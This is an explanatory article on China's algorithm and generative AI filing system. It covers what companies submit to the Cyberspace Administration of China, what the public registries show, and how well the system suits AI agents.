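# What China's algorithm filing system reveals and conceals, and whether it can oversee AI agents

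## What is the filing system, and who has to file?

China requires companies to file information with the government about certain algorithms and AI services they offer to the public. The Chinese term is *beian* (备案), translated as "filing" or "record-filing". The requirement began in March 2022 with the algorithms that decide what people see in news feeds, video apps and online shops, and regulators then extended it to deepfake tools, image generators and chatbots. A company describes its system, assesses the risks itself and sends the paperwork to the regulator. The regulator publishes a small part of it and issues a filing number for the company to display in its product.

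China has no general AI law. Its filing system is based on three sets of departmental rules, which bind companies but rank below national legislation, and on a good deal of administrative practice that the rules do not mention.

### The regulator and the meaning of filing

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main regulator of online content. It came to prominence in 2013 through a crackdown on social media, according to the foreword to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of one of its earlier regulations. DigiChina's editors thought that regulation reflected a worry that online services could unsettle public opinion or help people to mobilise. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes the CAC as the principal AI regulator, which led the drafting of most of the AI rules, runs the filing procedures and coordinates enforcement. Other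 bodies, including the industry and public security ministries and the market regulator, supervise AI within their own fields. The CAC also has an office in each province, and these offices do part of the filing work.

Filing is an ordinary tool of Chinese administration and much older than any rule on AI. Under the Heilongjiang provincial government's trial rules on administrative filing, *黑龙江省行政备案管理办法（试行）* (2025), an agency receives materials about an activity, archives them and uses them as a basis for supervision. None of these steps involves granting permission. The central government has tried to keep it that way. The National Development and Reform Commission's *《市场准入负面清单（2025年版）》有关情况的说明* (2025), the official note to the national list of restricted industries, forbids authorities to set up disguised licences under the name of filing.

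Since 2005, though, the Ministry of Information Industry's *非经营性互联网信息服务备案管理办法* has barred anyone from running a non-commercial website in mainland China without a filing. Commercial sites need a licence instead. A duty to file can therefore keep a service offline just as a licence requirement can. The legal difference is that an authority issuing a licence judges whether the activity should go ahead, while one accepting a filing, in principle, only checks that the required documents are there. Chinese administrative lawyers disagree about how to classify algorithm filing. *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (Liu, 2025) acknowledges the dispute and argues that algorithm filing should count as a purely factual act of administration.

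### Three founding rules

The rules on algorithmic recommendation came first, taking effect on 1 March 2022. The CAC issued them with the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), they cover five types of algorithm: those that generate or synthesise content, personalise recommendations, rank and select, search and filter, or dispatch and make decisions. The last type includes software that matches supply with demand or plans a route.

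Article 24 requires providers to file if their services have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", a phrase that has determined who must file ever since. Within ten working days of starting the service, a provider must submit its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. It must also report changes within ten working days, and cancel the filing within twenty if it shuts the service down. Article 25 gives the authorities thirty working days to accept the filing and publish it. The only ground for refusal it gives is incomplete materials. Article 27 separately requires a security assessment under other state regulations.

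The online filing system opened on the day the rules took effect, as China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022) recorded. A day earlier, the CAC had issued a notice that singled out companies able to influence public opinion, according to TechNode's *Regulators prioritize public opinion control as China's new algorithm rules take effect* (2022).

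The second set of rules took effect on 10 January 2023 and covers "deep synthesis", the regulators' name for using deep learning and similar techniques to create text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The definition in Article 23 includes question-and-answer dialogue as well as deepfakes, according to AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), an English version in an archive of AI laws. Chatbots therefore fell under the filing duty before China had any rule specifically on generative AI. Article 19 extended the duty from service providers to their "technical supporters", the firms that supply the underlying technology. The official text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), requires both groups to follow the filing procedure in the 2022 rules, a cross-reference missing from the English version. Article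 13 requires app stores to check that deep synthesis apps have filed.

The CAC and six other regulators issued the third set, the interim measures on generative AI, on 10 July 2023, as the Library of Congress reported in *China* (2023), and it took effect on 15 August. It applies to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface (API). It does not apply to companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Article 17, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), repeats the phrase about public opinion and social mobilisation, and requires both a security assessment and an algorithm filing under the 2022 rules.

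On paper, then, Article 17 created no new procedure. The three sets of rules also overlap. Wang and Yang, in *企业如何正确认识算法备案*, a law firm's note for companies, point out that deep synthesis and generative AI both fall under the "generate or synthesise" category of the 2022 rules.

In practice, the CAC required more than the algorithm filing. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on interviews conducted from April to June 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had between them taken AI companies through the process. They described a "dual registration system", in which the CAC had kept the old algorithm filing and added a second, far more demanding one for generative models, at first by using a 2018 security assessment for new technologies. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one of the lawyers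 said. Lawyers' summaries of the law have since come to reflect this practice. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) summarises the 2023 measures as requiring "generative AI filing or registration", although Article 17 mentions only algorithm filing.

### The public-opinion trigger

None of the three sets of rules defines "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities". The nearest thing to an official definition is Article 2 of the 2018 regulation on security assessments. In DigiChina's translation, it lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short video, live streaming, mini-apps and similar services or functions. It also covers any other service that gives the public a channel to express opinions or that could move people "to engage in specific activities".

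Chatbots don't fit easily on this list. The listed services mostly let people communicate with one another, but someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe isn't communicating with other people. A narrow reading might have exempted many AI products from filing.

Regulators have interpreted the filing duty broadly. Wang and Yang advise companies that any service offering information to the public may qualify. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, conclude that in practice the duty covers all public-facing AI services, including image generators, APIs open to users and products from foreign developers. Some of Bit Wise's informants thought it could extend to products meant only for business customers. The limits of the duty remain uncertain, because law firms have reason to advise caution and the CAC has set no numerical threshold in the three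 rules. But actual filings also suggest a broad interpretation. In November 2025 an in-car assistant for Mercedes-Benz passed national filing, as the Beijing municipal government announced in *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing*. The assistant gives directions and adjusts the cabin, so its capacity for social mobilisation is not obvious.

The 2023 measures contain the firmest exclusion, which covers systems that the public cannot use. For example, a bank that runs a model only for its own staff does not have to file it as a generative AI service.

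### Three routes

Companies now face three procedures, which the Guangzhou municipal government sets out in *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies. The lightest, local registration (*dengji*, 登记), is for an application that calls someone else's model that has already passed its own filing.

| Route | Who uses it | Which office | How demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Providers of recommendation, ranking, search, dispatch or generative algorithms that meet the public-opinion trigger, and technical supporters of deep synthesis services | Central CAC, through the national online system | Forms and a self-assessment; largely a formality, according to Bit Wise's interviewees |
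| Generative AI filing | Providers of public-facing generative services that meet the trigger, typically with a model of their own | Provincial CAC office first, then the central CAC | Many more documents, and officials test the model |
| Local registration | Providers of public-facing applications that directly call an already filed model | Provincial or other local CAC office | Fewer documents, with no security assessment report |

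The division between central and local work is less clear than in the table. Guangzhou's guide gives the same steps for generative AI filing and registration, ending with the central CAC. But MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) relays CAC figures that attribute registrations to local regulators. Provinces may handle registration differently, as Bit Wise suspected they did with testing.

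Suppose a company in Guangzhou has trained its own language model and wants to launch a chatbot app that can also search the web and rank the results. It must verify itself as a company in the online system before it can enter an algorithm. It then files the chatbot's algorithm as a service provider. If it also sells the model to other businesses, it may need to file again as a technical supporter. Baidu has two such filings for its ERNIE model, one for the consumer app and website and another for business products. The search and ranking algorithms also need filings.

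The law gives the company ten working days after launch to do all this, but waiting until then is hardly practical. Wang and Yang found that the app stores of Huawei, Oppo, Vivo, Xiaomi and Tencent require proof of algorithm filing before they list a generative AI app.

The company next makes its generative AI filing. It collects a form from the Guangdong provincial office, to which it reports, then assesses its own model and submits the written results with test accounts. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the office is not satisfied, the company revises the model or the documents and resubmits. Once satisfied, the office sends the file to the central CAC for another review, after which the company receives a filing number. Some scholars regard this step as in effect a licence. In February 2026, Beijing officials said the average wait there was two months,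 according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

Practitioners do not quite agree on whether the chatbot's model needs both filings. Bit Wise's interviewees said that algorithm filing comes first, followed by the more demanding generative AI filing. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *China Trends and Developments*, describe a similar "dual filing" rule, but in their worked example only the search and ranking algorithms go through algorithm filing, and the generative component needs only generative AI filing. The published record favours the interviewees' account, because Pi and colleagues found that generative AI made up nearly 88 per cent of algorithm filings by 2025, which would be strange if generative products normally skipped algorithm filing.

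If a small tutoring firm builds an app on the Guangzhou company's model through its API, the firm can register locally and receives a different kind of number to display. But some services that use another company's model still go through national filing, as the Mercedes-Benz assistant did with Douyin's model Skylark. The difference may depend on whether the service uses the model "directly", since a company that adapts a borrowed model has arguably made a new one.

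### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task by taking actions, such as operating software, using accounts or calling other tools, and chooses at least some of the steps itself. The Legal 500 defines agents by their capacity for autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. For example, a chatbot asked about flights lists some, while an agent might also book one and pay for it.

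A chatbot's output usually does harm only through a person who reads it, and the provider can try to filter out false or forbidden answers first. An agent can act directly, for example by transferring money or deleting a file, and the result may be impossible to undo. The amount of harm depends heavily on which accounts and permissions the user has given the agent, and these can differ between two people using the same model. An agent can also do harm without producing any objectionable text.

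The original rules are mainly about information. The 2022 rules cover algorithms that "provide information to users", and the 2023 measures cover services that generate content. But some of the systems covered do more than provide information. The 2022 rules include dispatch algorithms, which send couriers and drivers to their next job, and the Mercedes-Benz assistant controls parts of the car. China has no binding rules specifically for agents, only a policy document from May 2026, so for now, whether an agent must file depends on how it fits rules written for recommendations and generated content.

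## What do companies tell the regulator?

The published part of a filing is a short summary. Companies also submit identity documents, answers about data and users, and a security self-assessment, which go only to the regulator. Outsiders know about the full file mainly from the blank forms.

In February 2022, the CAC released a user manual for its online filing system, with screenshots of many of the pages that companies fill in. Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, a newsletter article, goes through them field by field. Sheehan and Du (2022) examined the same screenshots in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Pi and colleagues had more material because they also collected the CAC's self-assessment templates. The forms show what officials thought worth asking, but not how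 fully or honestly companies answer.

An algorithm filing has three parts, covering the company, the algorithm and the product. The Guangzhou company from the earlier example, whose chatbot can search the web and rank the results, would fill in all three.

### The company

The company gives its name, registration number, address and website, and uploads its business licence. It also submits the legal representative's identity papers, a signed letter of commitment and the website filing or licence that sites in mainland China need. It must name an "algorithm responsible person" and prove that this person works there, so officials know whom to call if something goes wrong.

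The most substantial document in this block is a statement on how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, a note from the law firm Han Kun, Xie and Zhao (2023) single out this statement and the self-assessment as the important documents in an algorithm filing. Together they cover the company's organisation, internal rules and security measures. According to Liu, a company must also have a dedicated body for algorithm security, with management rules and a procedure for responding to incidents. Even a start-up with one product must therefore set up something like a security department, at least on paper, before the CAC will consider its algorithm.

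### The algorithm

The second block begins with the algorithm's type, name, launch date, version number and field of application. The company then uploads the self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish, each in a file of up to 20 megabytes.

*ChatGPT 新浪潮下的算法监管* (卢, 李 and colleagues, 2023), another Han Kun note, explains that a company can file once for an algorithm that it uses in an app, a website and a mini-program. If one app uses several algorithms, the company must file each separately. The Guangzhou company would thus write three self-assessments, one each for the algorithms that generate answers, search and rank.

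On another page, titled "detailed attributes", the company describes the algorithm in at most 200 Chinese characters, about a short paragraph, and picks its application scenario from a menu. The rest of the page has four parts, which 卢 and colleagues list as data, model, strategy, and risk and prevention.

In the data section, the company chooses from set options and answers yes or no to whether the inputs include biometric information, such as faces or voices, and whether they include identity information. An official learns from this that a service handles sensitive data, but not how much or how long the company keeps it.

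In the manual, the model part of the form is mostly about training data. The company names and briefly describes the open-source datasets it used and those it built itself. Pekingnology noticed that this section was optional, so a company could leave it blank, although Sheehan and Du treat it as a requirement to name every dataset and its source. The form may have changed since 2022. Pi and colleagues, working from documents available in 2025, list data sources, model architecture and algorithm logic among the detailed attributes, but don't distinguish compulsory fields from optional ones.

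The manual has no screenshots of the last two parts, strategy and risk, so Pekingnology tried to infer their contents from the 2022 rules and the CAC's official explanation. "Strategy" might mean techniques such as giving some content less weight or breaking up runs of similar items. The risks might include discrimination, addiction and charging loyal customers higher prices. These are sensible guesses for a shopping or video app, but they give little idea of what a chatbot company enters.

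### The product

The third block covers the product that uses the algorithm. According to Pekingnology, the company states what the product does, how people access it, whom it serves, whether users must register under their real names and whether the product already has any government approval it needs. The company also describes each function in fewer than 500 characters.

Pi and colleagues also list the "access path", the route through the product to the algorithm. For the Guangzhou company, this might be opening the app, tapping the chat tab and typing a question. An official could follow these steps to try the function. The company also reports its monthly active users, the controls it offers over personalisation and its measures to protect minors. According to Guangzhou's guide, a technical supporter, which may have no consumer product, can instead describe how it supplies its technology.

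This block gives the regulator a rough sense of scale, so an official can at least tell a recommendation algorithm with 300 million users from one with 3,000, even though both go through the same procedure.

### The seven self-assessment templates

In 2022, Sheehan and Du could see only that companies had to upload a self-assessment, and they thought its contents could be anything from cursory to comprehensive. The templates partly resolve this uncertainty. The CAC has seven of them because it divides two of the five legal types of algorithm. Search and filtering have separate templates, as do service providers and technical supporters of generative AI.

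All seven require the company to describe how it reduces risks and protects users' rights. The table shows what else each one requires, using Pi and colleagues' classification.

| Template | Typical use | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised recommendation | A video feed | Content governance, diversity safeguards |
| Information retrieval | A search engine | Content governance, diversity safeguards |
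| Content filtering | Detecting illegal posts | Content governance |
| Ranking and selection | A list of trending topics | Content governance, diversity safeguards |
| Dispatch and decision-making | Assigning orders to couriers | Decision evaluation, model security |
| Generative AI, technical supporter | A model sold to other businesses | Model security, data security |
| Generative AI, service provider | A consumer chatbot | Content governance, model security, data security |

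"Content governance" is short for content ecosystem governance, the regulators' term for keeping banned or harmful material out of a service and promoting material they approve of. Diversity safeguards are meant to stop a service from showing people more and more of the same thing. For example, Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, mixes in some categories that a user seldom watches.

Pi and colleagues found that the templates for recommendation and ranking focus on bias, manipulation and users' autonomy, while those for generative AI focus mainly on national security, misinformation and harmful output.

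Only the dispatch template requires "decision evaluation". A dispatch algorithm often gives instructions that someone has to carry out, so a bad decision can do harm without any bad content. For example, it may give a courier too little time to cross a city safely. Sheehan and Du mention that the 2022 rules responded in part to the dangerous working conditions that such algorithms created for delivery drivers.

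An AI agent resembles a dispatch algorithm in this respect, but a company that files its agent as a generative service would use a generative template. Suppose the Guangzhou company turns its chatbot into an agent that books flights. Its self-assessment would have to cover the security of the model and its data, and how the company keeps forbidden material out of the answers. The template would not require a section on whether the agent picks the right flight or checks with the user before paying.

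The gap may be smaller in practice. A careful company could discuss mistaken bookings under risk mitigation, which every template includes. If the agent relied on a separate route-planning algorithm, the company might have to file that algorithm using the dispatch template. It is also unclear how much decision evaluation would help, because Pi and colleagues name the requirement without listing its questions. Those questions might be too specific to couriers and drivers to be of much use for a booking agent.

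Still, very few filings include an evaluation of decisions. In January 2023, only four of the 223 algorithms on the register (1.79 per cent) were dispatch algorithms, according to 卢 and colleagues' figures. Generative AI has since come to dominate the register, so most filings now use templates that do not require such an evaluation.

### The extra documents for generative AI

For a generative AI filing, the company prepares a second, larger set of documents for the provincial CAC office. Under Guangzhou's guide, the company first provides general information about the service, the algorithm's mechanism, the training data and content moderation. It then attaches a filing form, a security assessment report, a service agreement, a privacy policy, annotation rules, blocked keywords and test questions. Bit Wise lists these attachments as the appendices to a filing, except for the form and the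 privacy policy.

The service agreement contains the terms that users accept. An official can learn from it which uses the company forbids and what the company does about users who break the terms. The privacy policy covers the personal data that the service collects.

Annotation rules are instructions for the people who label or grade training material, and they are probably the best evidence in the file of what the company tried to teach its model. For example, a company might tell annotators to mark down any answer that gives medical advice without a warning. An official who later sees such warnings in the chatbot's answers would know the company had trained for them.

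An official can read the list of blocked keywords and quickly spot a missing one. The test questions show what the company thought worth checking, so an official would notice if it had tested hundreds of political questions and none about self-harm. Officials can also compare the annotation rules, keywords and questions with a technical standard that covers how to prepare them.

The company also supplies details of its programming interface and two kinds of test account, one with and one without the moderation layer, the filters that check what goes into and comes out of the model. If the model answers a forbidden question on the unmoderated account but the moderated one blocks it, the filters are stopping the answer, rather than the model itself. This matters because a business customer might use the same model with weaker filters or none.

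Guangzhou's guide requires the same documents for a local registration, except the security assessment report. The tutoring firm from the earlier example therefore still has to submit its keywords, test questions and annotation rules, although a firm that has not trained a model may have little to put in the annotation rules.

The security assessment report is separate from the self-assessment in an algorithm filing, although Bit Wise's list calls both self-assessments. In early 2023, 卢 and colleagues asked the authorities about the security assessment that the 2022 rules require, and learned that it was a separate duty and that companies had no way to submit it yet. They suggested that companies do the assessment anyway and keep the records. Some companies preparing to go public had instead submitted reports through a national internet security platform, which Xie and Zhao describe as belonging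 to the police. By August 2023, Xie and Zhao found that assessments for generative AI had become substantial, covering staffing, data security, operations, account management and content review.

### Source code and model weights

The CAC published its first 30 algorithms in August 2022, and the news coverage gave the impression that companies had handed over their trade secrets. The BBC reported in a headline, quoted by Pekingnology, that internet giants were giving "algorithm data" to the government. Bloomberg reported that it was unclear how much of their underlying software the companies had revealed in private. Some observers concluded that the state now had direct access to the algorithms or their code.

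The evidence suggests that companies do not give the regulator their source code. The manual's visible pages have no field for it. Companies type short descriptions, choose from menus and upload documents. The 20-megabyte limit would leave room for a good deal of code, but not for the weights of a large language model, which are the numbers it learns in training. A model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes in a common format. Sheehan and Du concluded that direct access to algorithms or code "does not appear to be the case", and they had further reporting to support this.

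Lawyers offer similar reassurance, though their evidence is weaker. 卢 and colleagues tell companies that they need not disclose core commercial or technical secrets, and cite the published entries, which contain only general descriptions. But those entries would look the same if companies had given the CAC their code in confidence.

Guangzhou's guide is better evidence about generative models because it is an official list for the more demanding procedure. The list includes test accounts and interface details, but not code or weights. Bit Wise's interviewees also described officials testing models through accounts. An official with only an account can question the model and read its answers, but can't examine its internal workings or run it on a government computer. The company hosts the model, so the official also has to trust that the account runs the version the public will get.

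Companies therefore probably do not hand over code or weights in a routine filing, but officials may still see them in some cases. The manual does not show two parts of the form, provincial offices may ask for extra material, and an investigation could go further than a filing. If a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, the regulator can download them too.

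### What the regulator does not get

An algorithm filing gives officials at most the names and short descriptions of training datasets, and even these were optional in the 2022 manual. The generative AI filing includes more about training data, but Guangzhou's guide describes this as information about the data, not a copy of it.

The filing also contains little about how well a system works. Sheehan and Du compare it with model cards, short documents in which developers describe a model's intended use, limits and performance. Model cards often show whether a model performs worse for some groups of people. The Chinese filing concentrates on security, and the visible pages of the manual have no field for an error rate. A company could describe its safeguards at length without telling the regulator how often its system is wrong.

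Liu complains that the required information is superficial and does not become more detailed as the risk rises. The seven templates are tailored to the type of algorithm, not to the harm it could do, so a chatbot that helps with homework and one that discusses cancer treatment both use the template for generative service providers.

Most of the file also dates from around the launch, when the company has plans for the service but little experience of it in use. The company must report changes to the information it has filed, and the national safety standard requires it to monitor outputs and manage risks after deployment, according to Pi and colleagues. But none of the documents they list is a record of accidents, complaints or failed safeguards. The regulator may learn of these from users, the press or other sources.

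The visible forms have no specific place for companies to list the tools, accounts and permissions an agent can use, or to say how these differ between users.

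## What can the public see in the registries?

The public sees a few lines about each accepted filing. The CAC publishes one set of lists for algorithm filings and another for generative AI filings, and its local offices publish lists of registrations. Readers can learn that a company has filed and roughly when, but they can rarely learn in any detail what the system does.

### Weibo's "hot search"

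Weibo is a Chinese social network, and its "hot search" list ranks the topics that are getting the most attention. In 2022 the CAC published Weibo's filing for the algorithm behind the list. Sheehan and Du describe the public filings of that year as usually a single page with six short answers, under headings such as "Algorithm Fundamentals" and "Algorithm Operating Mechanism". Weibo's explanation of its ranking amounts to a formula:

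*score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient*

Suppose a topic gets 100 points for searches, 60 for discussion and 40 for sharing. Its score would be 300 with a coefficient of 1.5 and 100 with a coefficient of 0.5. The coefficient could therefore move a topic far up or down the list.

Sheehan and Du thought the description was so general that someone who knew nothing about this algorithm could have guessed it. That may be slightly harsh, because an outsider might have expected interaction to be added to the other three items. If interaction instead multiplies their sum, a topic that many people look up but few respond to can rank low. But without numbers or a definition of each kind of popularity, nobody outside Weibo can use the formula to check a ranking.

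The formula also has no term for removing a topic from the list, so the entry can't help a user who suspects that Weibo removed one for political reasons. The CAC's template for ranking algorithms requires a company to explain how it keeps banned material out, so Weibo presumably explained this in its self-assessment, which is not public.

Sheehan and Du also found early entries for "security risk identification" algorithms, whose stated purpose is to "dispose of illegal information and content". The presence of these moderation tools confirms that companies file software that removes posts as well as software that recommends them.

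### Apple Intelligence and DeepSeek

Entries for generative services are shorter still. The CAC's first list of these services, published on 2 April 2024, gave each model's name, company, territory and number, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service. None of these fields describes how the service works.

One recent entry is for Apple Intelligence, Apple's AI features for its devices. Apple completed the filing on 8 July 2026 under the number Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057, according to a Chinese technology news report, 快科技's *国行iPad/Mac能用上AI了！Apple智能备案新增平板、笔记本* (2026). The CAC announced it a week later with six other services that run on phones. 凤凰网科技's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026) identifies the filing company as Apple Technology Development (Shanghai). On 9 November the CAC's Shanghai office announced that the filing now also covered tablets and laptops.

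A reader learns which legal entity is responsible for the service, which local office handled it and which devices it covers. The number also contains the digits 20250616, which look like a date. If Apple submitted its file on 16 June 2025, the procedure took almost thirteen months, but the digits could also mean something else.

It is harder to find out whose model Apple uses, because none of the four fields in the 2024 list is for a supplier. A reader would have to learn this from the news. Reuters reported in August, according to 凤凰网科技, that Apple had trained a language model for China with support from the technology company Alibaba. Alibaba has also said that users will be able to call its own model, Qwen, through Siri, the writing tools and the visual search feature.

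The registries also don't show whether a service is available. Reporting on the Cyberspace Administration of China's July announcement, NetEase warned that a completed filing did not mean Apple had launched the features. Apple opened them to Chinese users of a developer test version on 4 November and planned a general release for December.

Among these examples, Apple Intelligence is the closest to an AI agent. When Apple presented it in 2024, its features included carrying out operations across apps, according to the same NetEase report. 快科技 found that the Chinese test version could summarise notifications, suggest email replies, edit photos and translate, but lacked the full conversational version of Siri. A reader cannot tell from the name and number which of these abilities the CAC has accepted. Apple's filing visibly changed when the company added tablets and laptops. If Apple let the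 system send email replies without asking, instead of only suggesting them, that could matter far more to the user, but the published fields would look the same.

The CAC sorts some services by type. Its latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), counts three new services that run on phones and one for humanlike interaction. It doesn't count agents separately, so readers can't tell from the totals how many filed services can take actions.

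The Chinese AI company DeepSeek appears in both registries. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) lists it among the generative services filed by the end of March 2025. Pi and colleagues found that it had already appeared in the algorithm registry in June 2024, seven months before the launch that made it world-famous.

An attentive reader could therefore have learned in mid-2024 that DeepSeek was preparing or offering a generative service in China. But nothing in the entry made the company stand out from hundreds of others. In August 2024, for example, the CAC listed 487 deep synthesis algorithms in a single batch, according to *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation. DeepSeek may also have made its first filing for an earlier model.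 Companies give the CAC a version number, but it isn't among the published fields that Pi and colleagues list, so a reader can't tell whether a product still uses the model that the company originally filed.

### How publication works

The CAC posts algorithm filings on its website in batches, each as a Word document. An entry typically includes the algorithm's name and type, the company, the product, its main purpose and the filing number. Pi and colleagues found no online tool for searching or filtering the entries. To find out how many algorithms Tencent has filed, a reader must download all the documents and combine them.

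The generative lists can be even harder to use. 新华网's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), the state news agency's copy of the July announcement on phone services, shows the seven entries only as a picture. 第一财经's *北京市新增106款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), a business news report on the 106 new registrations Beijing's CAC office announced in November 2026, also shows the list as a picture. Readers can't search these pictures for a company's name without first converting them to text.

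The registries are easier to use for someone who starts from a product. The CAC requires apps to show which filed or registered service they use, including the model's name and number, in a prominent place or on the product's details page. 京报网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) states the same requirement for Beijing companies, which must also label the content their services generate. A parent could look up the number shown in a homework app, but would have to guess from the names to find all filed homework apps, because the generative list has no field for a service's purpose or intended users.

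The public cannot see most of what is in a filing. Companies write their own text for publication, and the CAC does not publish the self-assessments, technical details or evaluation results. A chatbot that passes its tests at the first attempt gets the same kind of entry as one that passes only after several rounds of changes. The entry also has no field for conditions of acceptance, such as a company's agreement to add stronger filters.

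The lists also contain only completed filings, so users can't tell why a chatbot is missing. The CAC may have refused it, its application may be stalled, the company may never have applied, or the product may not need a filing. Researchers can't calculate how often companies fail, because the lists don't show how many applied.

Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. A published list of blocked keywords would help people evade the filters, and detailed test results could reveal weaknesses to attackers. These reasons do not apply to the date of an application, the number of refusals or a statement that a service can make payments, so the CAC could publish this information without exposing anyone's model.

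### What the algorithm registry shows in aggregate

Critics of algorithm registers elsewhere have called them "transparency theatre", a show of openness that doesn't help anyone understand or challenge a system. Weibo's formula would be a fair example. Pi and colleagues reply that a register with poor individual entries can still be useful as a whole, because researchers can see who is building what and how this changes over time.

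A compilation of the CAC's documents up to November 2025 lists 5,822 algorithms filed by 3,787 entities, up from 223 algorithms in January 2023. Growth accelerated in mid-2023 and came almost entirely from generative AI. By November 2025, companies offering generative services to the public accounted for 67.3 per cent of entries, and companies supplying generative technology to other businesses for another 20 per cent.

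About 76 per cent of the entities had only one algorithm on the list. The five with the most were Tencent (33), ByteDance (23), Baidu (19), SenseTime (16) and Xiaobing, a chatbot company that began as part of Microsoft (14). Together these five had 105 entries, less than 2 per cent of the total. A regulator that wanted to check every filed algorithm regularly would have to deal with thousands of companies.

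Pi and colleagues infer that most of the filers are small. This is plausible, but the number of filings is a poor measure of a company's size or importance, and DeepSeek, for example, had only two. Filings are also counted by legal entity, so a group that files through four subsidiaries could look like four companies with one algorithm each.

The registry has some value for mapping the industry. As evidence that AI development is concentrated in a few major hubs, Pi and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of generative AI registrations by Kendra Schaefer for the consultancy Trivium China. Recent totals are consistent with this. Beijing had 325 generative AI filings on 28 October 2026, according to 京报网, or about 26 per cent of the national total three days later.

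### The generative AI totals

The CAC counts generative filings and local registrations separately. The table below combines its figures from several reports. The 2023 figures come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), the 2024 figures from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and the 2025 figures from MLex. The early 2026 figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* and its entry of the same title for March and April. The May and June figures come from 钛媒体's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the July and August figures from 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The last row comes from the CAC's notice of 20 November. The April totals are the February totals plus the new entries.

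| Period | New filings | New registrations | Total filings | Total registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To December 2023 | | | 64 | |
| 2024 | 238 | | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 | 748 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 | 796 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 | 868 | 530 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

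In the first ten months of 2026, the authorities accepted 497 filings and 520 registrations, more of each than in all of 2025. New filings rose by about a tenth from May–June to September–October, while new registrations more than tripled. If both continued at the September–October pace, registered applications would outnumber filed services by about May 2027.

As registrations make up a larger share of entries, more of the listed products will have gone through the lighter procedure, which requires no security assessment report. That may be reasonable for a tutoring app that passes questions to a filed chatbot. It is less clearly reasonable for an application that gives the model new things to do, such as making bookings, since the original tests may not have covered them.

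The reasons for the surge are less clear. More small companies may be building on other companies' models, which is cheaper than training their own. But the counts also depend on how fast officials work, so a local office clearing a backlog can cause a sudden jump. Beijing added 106 registrations in November, bringing its total to 352. The low figures for January and February may partly reflect the Lunar New Year holiday.

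Every total in the table, from 64 filings in 2023 to 1,245 in 2026, is the previous total plus the new entries, with nothing subtracted for cancelled filings. Companies must cancel a filing when they shut a service down, and in a market that changes this quickly, it would be surprising if no filed service had closed in three years. The CAC calls its totals cumulative, and they probably count every service that has ever completed the procedure, including those no longer running.

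### Why the two registries differ in size

The algorithm registry had 5,822 entries in November 2025. At the end of that year, the generative lists had 748 filed services and 435 registered applications. The two registries count different things, so dividing 748 by 5,822 does not give the share of algorithms that passed the more demanding procedure.

The algorithm registry has an entry for each algorithm, while the generative AI lists have one for each service. For a single app, the Guangzhou company from the earlier example would have three entries in the algorithm registry but only one generative AI filing. It would perhaps have a fourth registry entry if it also supplied the technology to other businesses.

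The algorithm registry is also broader, covering recommendation feeds, search engines and courier dispatch, which need no generative AI filing. It is older, and its procedure is easier to complete.

These differences don't explain everything. About 3,900 of the 5,822 entries were for generative services offered to the public, more than three times the combined number of generative filings and registrations. Some of these entries are probably for older kinds of products. Han Kun (2023) noted that the online system puts deep synthesis under the same menu option as other algorithms that generate content, so a face-swapping filter or voice changer may well count as generative AI. Other companies may have completed the algorithm filing and then failed or abandoned the harder procedure.

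This last group would give outsiders a rough idea of how many companies the tests keep out. But the company's name is the only descriptive field that the two lists clearly share. A researcher could look for companies that appear in the algorithm registry but not in the generative lists, though many of them would be absent for innocent reasons.

### Subsidies and local pride

Some local governments pay companies to file. Shenzhen offers up to one million yuan (roughly $140,000) for each registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues, who conclude that filing serves industrial policy as well as regulation. For a start-up with a few employees, the payment could far exceed the cost of the paperwork.

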